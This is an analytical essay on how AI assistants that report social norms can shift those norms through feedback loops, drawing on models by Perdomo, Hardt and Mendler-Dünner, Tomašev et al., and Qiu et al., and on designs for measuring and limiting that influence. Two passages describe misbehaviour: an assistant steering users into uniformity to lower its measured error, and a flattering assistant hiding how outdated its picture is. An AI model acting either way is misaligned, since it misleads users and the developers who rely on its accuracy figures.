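In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose 30 per cent of hosts would ask before recording if the assistant announced that nobody does, and 80 per cent would if it announced that everybody does. If the response rises evenly in between, 60 per cent will ask when the assistant announces that 60 per cent do.

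### Stable forecasts and good ones

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if the data it brings about give no reason to change it. The announcement of 60 per cent is stable. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the smallest average error of any forecast, with each measured after people have responded to it.

An announcement that comes true can have a larger average error than one that doesn't. Suppose the developer scores the assistant on each host by squaring the difference between the announced share and what the host does, counting 1 for asking and 0 for not asking. If the assistant announces 60 per cent, 60 per cent of hosts ask, and the average error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it announces 100 per cent, only 80 per cent ask, but the average error falls to 0.20 because the hosts behave more alike and are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues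 make the same point with a biased coin.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, or predicting people as they are, and steering, or changing them so they are easier to predict. A low error doesn't show which of these an assistant has done, so a developer who rewards accuracy after deployment may reward the assistant for making people more uniform.

A stable forecast is not necessarily a good one either. In an office that trusted the assistant completely, any share it announced would come true. If it announced 50 per cent, half the hosts would ask, so the announcement would be right on average but useless for predicting who would ask. An announcement of zero or 100 per cent would also come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecast can be exactly right on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.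 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them.

### An error that stays at 4 points

Suppose 50 per cent of a firm's employees would favour asking if they had no assistant. The assistant's reading is always 4 points higher than current support. Employees form their opinions half from what they would think anyway and half from the assistant's reading, so in each round

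support = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × the last reading.

| Round | Support | Assistant's reading | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| 1 | 52% | 56% | 4 points |
| 2 | 53% | 57% | 4 points |
| 3 | 53.5% | 57.5% | 4 points |
| Eventually | 54% | 58% | 4 points |

A developer who checks the reading against a new survey every year will find the same small error each time and may conclude that nothing is getting worse. But support has moved 4 points from where it would otherwise have been, and the reading is 8 points above that level. Comparing the reading with current opinion cannot reveal either gap.

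The shift depends heavily on the weight people give the reading. If the weight is w, support settles 4w / (1 − w) points too high, which is 1 point when w is 0.2 and 16 points when w is 0.8. If the weight were 1, support would rise by 4 points every round until everybody favoured asking. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a single stable forecast if people respond to it weakly enough, but may never settle if they respond more strongly.

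Competition between assistants might reduce each one's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple model in which two firms with interchangeable services both lose all power to steer their users. But language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes about norms, so employees who consulted two of them could get much the same wrong estimate from both.

If the developer finds the 4-point error and subtracts it, support drifts back to 50 per cent. But even a reading without error can slow a change. Suppose a leaked transcript would raise support from 50 to 60 per cent at once if there were no assistant. The assistant's last reading is still 50, so support rises only to 55, then to 57.5, and so on.

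### A model of users who fall behind

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper from July, study this kind of delay. In their model, each user has a personal assistant. V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's picture of those values. E, the environment, stands for the values that would serve the user best under present conditions. In its simplest form, the model has two equations for what happens in each step:

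change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture, w is how fast the user learns from the environment, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it represents influence on the user. The full simulations follow 1,000 users with 60 values each, and also include random exploration and the pull of each user's acquaintances.

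The defaults are 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w. Suppose the environment moves steadily in one direction by a distance v per step. Eventually the user and the assistant both follow at that speed. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to the user in each step, so it moves by v when the gap is 10v. It also pulls the user back by a tenth of that gap, or v per step. To advance by v despite this pull, the user has to learn 2v per step from the environment. Learning closes a twentieth of the user's lag behind the environment in each step, so the lag must be 40v. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20v.

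In general, the user's lag is v(α + λ) / (λw), and the gap between user and assistant is v / λ.

| Assistant's influence (α) | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20v | 30v | 10v |
| 0.1 (default) | 40v | 50v | 10v |
| 0.5 | 120v | 130v | 10v |

The gap is the same in every row. A developer who tests only how well the assistant's estimate fits its users will get the same result whether the assistant has no influence on them or has made them fall six times as far behind. The users won't notice much either. In the model, they delegate tasks to the assistant with probability exp(−5 × gap²), which is 99.8 per cent in all three cases when the norm drifts steadily at the default speed of 0.002 per step.

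The lag grows if users also learn about their surroundings through the assistant, for example by asking it what their colleagues think. Tomašev and colleagues model this by replacing part of the environment the user perceives with the assistant's picture of it. When half is replaced, the default lag rises from 40v to 90v.

These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of its effect in real life. Nobody has measured α for real users, and a step has no fixed length, so 20 extra steps of lag could mean three weeks or twenty years. The doubling also requires the environment to move steadily in one direction. In most of the paper's simulations, the environment wanders at random. Under the same two equations, the assistant then increases the user's typical distance from the environment by only about a third, because the environment often turns back towards where the user already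 is.

The model also describes people's own values, which correspond to personal normative beliefs. It has no separate variable for users' beliefs about what others approve of, although an assistant might shift those beliefs much faster than users' own values.

### Sudden shocks and flattering assistants

Tomašev and colleagues also tested sudden changes. They moved the environment by 0.8 units and counted the steps until users' average utility, which measures how well their values fit the environment, returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistant had more influence. Recovery times rose sharply when the assistant was persuasive (α above 0.25) and updated slowly (λ below 0.1).

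In a smaller simulation with a shock of 1.5 units, users recovered quickly when α was 0.1 but seemed trapped when it was 0.5, though the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. If the other settings were the defaults, the two equations imply that with α at 0.5, about 37 per cent of the distance would remain at that point and would still be shrinking. The slowest part of that distance would halve every 89 steps, compared with 32 steps when α is 0.1 and 14 without the assistant. The paper's appendix proves that users in the basic model always recover eventually.

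Value lock-in occurs when values or norms stop adapting because something keeps pulling them back to an earlier position. The basic model delays adaptation long enough to matter, but it doesn't produce lock-in in this strict sense.

A sycophantic assistant can hide how out of date its picture is. The paper represents this by making users perceive only part of the gap. With a gap of 0.5, users delegate about 29 per cent of their tasks without flattery, and about 78 per cent if flattery hides four-fifths of the squared gap. But in the model, the assistant's pull on users does not depend on how much they use it, so a user who delegated nothing would still feel all of it. The model therefore shows how flattery keeps people using an outdated assistant, but not how the extra use would change their values.

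### Groups with different needs

In the model, social pressure can reduce differences between groups. If the best values for two groups are +1 and −1, and members of each group give equal weight to what they learn from their own environment and to the other group, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, which suits neither. Personal assistants don't cause this, because in an unchanging environment each assistant's estimate eventually matches its user's values and no longer pulls on them.

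The result changes if the developer also builds in its own values. Suppose these lie at 0, and the assistant's picture moves towards them as fast as it moves towards the user. At the default influence, the groups settle at +0.25 and −0.25. The pull is permanent because the developer's values never move to match the user's. An assistant that refuses to record secretly in any office pulls in this way on offices where nobody minds. The refusal may well be right, but the developer can't treat those offices' later norms as independent support for it.

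A shared source of data could have a similar effect. When Tomašev and colleagues let the assistants of two unconnected users learn from each other's output, the assistants' estimates became closer to each other than to their own users. Well-connected people can also spread a delay. If the tenth of the population with outdated assistants includes the people with the most contacts, everyone else falls further behind than if that tenth were chosen at random.

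### If no set of values is best

The model's central assumption is that E exists independently of what people think and that moving towards it is good. This is plausible for some norms. Stricter hygiene during an epidemic, for example, protects people whether or not they approve of it. It is not plausible for greetings, because only people's expectations make a handshake better than a bow.

A change in the environment can also be for the worse. If a government began to punish people for defending a minority, silence would bring them more utility, and an assistant that held them to their earlier values would do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish harmful change from useful change. They prove that, under steady drift, more influence always means a larger error. But this result depends on counting every distance from E as an error, so it can't show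 that real assistants should have as little influence as possible.

One extension of the model lets the environment partly follow the users, as when a company rewrites its policy to match what employees think. External causes, such as new technology, still push the environment in one direction. If institutions respond to users as fast as users learn from the environment, the environment moves at half the speed of the external push when the assistant has no influence, and at a third of the speed of the push when the assistant has its default influence. The paper calls this "double stagnation", because users with outdated views hold back the institutions that they would otherwise learn from.

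If the external push is removed, the assistant's outdated estimate permanently cancels part of a change in the norm, rather than only delaying it as in the basic model. Suppose a firm's employees have come to favour asking before recording, at +1 on some scale, while the firm's policy and the assistant's estimate are both still at 0. Without the assistant, employees and policy would move towards each other and meet at 0.5. If the assistant pulls with the default strength, all three meet at about 0.33. The employees never recover the difference, because no independent best value is left to draw them back.

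This also removes the paper's standard for calling the result harmful. If all shared positions are equally good, 0.33 is no worse than 0.5. The developer then needs another standard, such as the norm people would have reached without the assistant or the one they would endorse after hearing the arguments. Either may be hard to establish.

The same problem affects the paper's proposed remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from E. This works in the simulations, especially if the assistant also updates faster, because otherwise its outdated estimate later pulls the user back. But a real assistant can't observe E. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would have to rely on indirect signals, and where no best set of values exists, there is nothing for those signals to indicate.

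### One assistant for everybody

Unlike the personal assistants in this model, an assistant that reports a group's norm learns from everyone and answers everyone. Qiu and colleagues looked for a feedback loop in ChatGPT conversations, and they also describe mathematically how such an assistant could entrench a false belief in a whole group.

In their model, users try to estimate an unknown number, which could be how many colleagues favour asking. Each user makes observations, tells the assistant the resulting belief, and receives an estimate that combines everyone's beliefs. Users treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. They then pass the result back to the assistant and count them again in the next round. If the loop is strong enough, chance errors in the early observations outweigh everything users observe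 later.

The loop is strong enough if

number of users × the assistant's trust in each user × each user's trust in the assistant > 1.

With 100 users, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong number if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 would mean trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Below this threshold, everyone eventually finds the right number. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a large group's opinion less per member, so the threshold isn't necessarily easier to reach with millions of users. The model also leaves out people's ability to check facts for themselves.

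Learning more from users thus reduces the delay in the DeepMind model but makes a false belief more likely in this one. But Tomašev and colleagues vary how quickly the assistant replaces old information, while Qiu and colleagues vary how much it treats each user's report as fresh evidence. A developer could therefore have the assistant update quickly and still give little weight to answers that may only repeat what it said earlier.

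### Measuring the assistant's own influence

A developer who measures 54 per cent support for a norm has to estimate whether it would have been 50 per cent without the assistant. The established way to measure influence is to vary the suspected cause at random. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) did this for search engines, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of about 57,000 everyday searches by more than 80 people. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, clicks on that result fell by 42 per cent on average. The experiment needed no control over the search engine, so outside researchers might be able to test an assistant in a similar way.

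A developer could randomise what the assistant says when users ask what colleagues think about recording. Half would be told the estimated percentage, and the other half would be told only that opinions differ. The developer would later survey both groups and compare their opinions and expectations. This works even if everyone uses the assistant, but it doesn't show what would happen without the assistant, because both groups use it.

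An experiment that shows the estimate to only a few people can also miss much of its effect. In the firm where the reading is 4 points too high, suppose a few employees see it and the rest see the correct 50 per cent. Those few move by 2 points, because they give the reading half the weight. If everybody sees it, support moves by 4 points, because people also respond to the changes in one another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that extending such experiments to a whole population requires that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. That assumption is reasonable for clicks on search results over a short period, but less reasonable for norms, which consist largely of beliefs about other people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites a study in which an AI system's influence spilled over into unrelated interactions between people.

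Randomising whole offices solves part of this problem, since colleagues who influence one another then hear the same wording, but it makes the estimate less precise. If offices have 50 employees each and 5 per cent of the variation in opinion lies between offices, 1,000 employees provide only as much information as about 290 independent people.

A staggered release gives the assistant to some offices earlier than others, ideally in a random order. Suppose support for a norm rises from 50 to 54 per cent in the early offices and from 50 to 51 per cent in those still waiting. If the 1-point rise reflects a general trend, the assistant's effect is 3 points. But if it came from waiting staff adopting the norm after meetings with staff from the early offices, the effect is 4 points. Comparing waiting offices that have many outside contacts with those that have few would help distinguish these explanations.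 Employees in the waiting offices may also be using another company's assistant. Once every office has the assistant, this comparison is no longer possible, although the developer can still stagger new features.

Later contact between people can't affect a survey taken before deployment, but the survey can't show what people would think now without the assistant. If support rises from 50 to 54 per cent after deployment, the cause could be the assistant, a new law or a leaked transcript. Where nearly everybody already uses assistants, it is too late to take a baseline for existing norms, and newer norms, such as the etiquette of AI notetakers, may never have existed without assistants. A developer can still survey people before releasing a feature that reports norms.

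People who rarely use assistants are another possible comparison group, but they may differ from others in ways that matter. Someone who avoids assistants out of concern for privacy probably favoured asking before recording all along. Rare users also work with heavy users and adapt to them. As use becomes nearly universal, the group gets smaller and less typical. Places where a feature arrived late for an unrelated reason, such as a translation delay, provide a more informative comparison.

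#### Consent

The ordinary consent of survey respondents is enough for a baseline or a comparison with light users. In a staggered release, the developer should also tell people in the waiting offices that they are part of a comparison. The employer can't consent on behalf of employees, who may not feel free to refuse.

Randomised wording needs more care because it deliberately changes what people believe about one another. Users can agree in advance to receive different wordings and learn the details afterwards, since knowing them earlier might change their answers. Every wording should be true, so the developer should not introduce a 4-point error to test its effect. People must be able to opt out, but this distorts the result, because those who care most about consent are likely to leave and may also be the ones who most want to be asked about recordings.

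Even if every user consents, the experiment affects colleagues who never agreed to it. A developer can't get permission from everyone a norm affects, but it can test only wordings it would be willing to show everybody, have an outside ethics board review the plan, and agree beforehand on what change in the norm would end the experiment.

### What a developer could change

The table shows where support eventually settles under several designs at the firm where people give the assistant's reading half the weight and that reading is 4 points too high.

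| Design | If support would be 50% without the assistant | If it would have risen to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 54% | 64% |
| Faster updating | 54% | 64%, but sooner |
| Showing the spread of views, if this halves the reading's weight | 51.3% | 61.3% |
| Citing an accurate survey from before the change | 50% | 55% |
| Declining to state a norm | 50% | 60% |

Faster updating reduces delay but not constant error, and it makes the estimate less steady. In the DeepMind model, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the user's lag from 40v to 24v. If the assistant updates from surveys of 1,000 people, the same change raises the typical chance error in its estimate from about 0.4 to 0.9 points. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustment could make real systems swing back and forth. A tracking filter involves the same compromise between delay and noise, but here faster updating also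 makes the assistant absorb the effects of its own statements more quickly.

Showing the spread of views means saying, for example, that 70 per cent of junior staff and 40 per cent of senior staff accept silent recording. This may make people less inclined to treat the majority view as a rule, and it keeps minority views visible. The halved weight in the table is an assumption, which a developer could test by randomising the wording. However, the system's answers are longer, and a user who wants to record secretly can pick the group that suits them. The figures for each group are also less reliable than the overall figure because they are based on fewer responses.

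If the assistant cites a dated human survey, its own errors don't enter the feedback loop. However, citing an old survey can keep opinion from shifting. In the last column of the table, support stays at 55 per cent for as long as the assistant keeps citing the old figure. Repeated surveys would let support reach 60 per cent, but they cost money, and later ones will also reflect any influence the assistant has already had.

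If the assistant declines to state a single norm, it avoids the direct influence of a stated figure. This looks like the best option in the table because the table is based on the assumption that people know what their colleagues think without being told. In the office of 100, people are mistaken about this, and they would stay mistaken if the assistant said nothing. The assistant also can't avoid giving some signals about the norm. If it offers to announce each recording, users will infer that announcing is normal, even if it never says so.

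The choice should therefore depend on what evidence exists. If there is a survey, the assistant should cite it with its date and show how opinion is divided. If the survey is several years old, the assistant should also say that opinion may have changed since. Without a survey, it shouldn't turn its own guess into a percentage, because users would probably give the number more weight than it deserves and the developer would have nothing to check it against. It can suggest that the user ask the colleagues instead.

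The developer should also keep a record of which norms the assistant has described to which offices. When a later survey finds that opinion has changed, the developer can check whether it changed more in offices where the assistant had described the norm. Users may ask about a norm because it is already changing, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but the developer can use it to decide where to run an experiment. The record must list only offices and topics, because an employer could use a record of individuals to find out who had asked about secret recordings.
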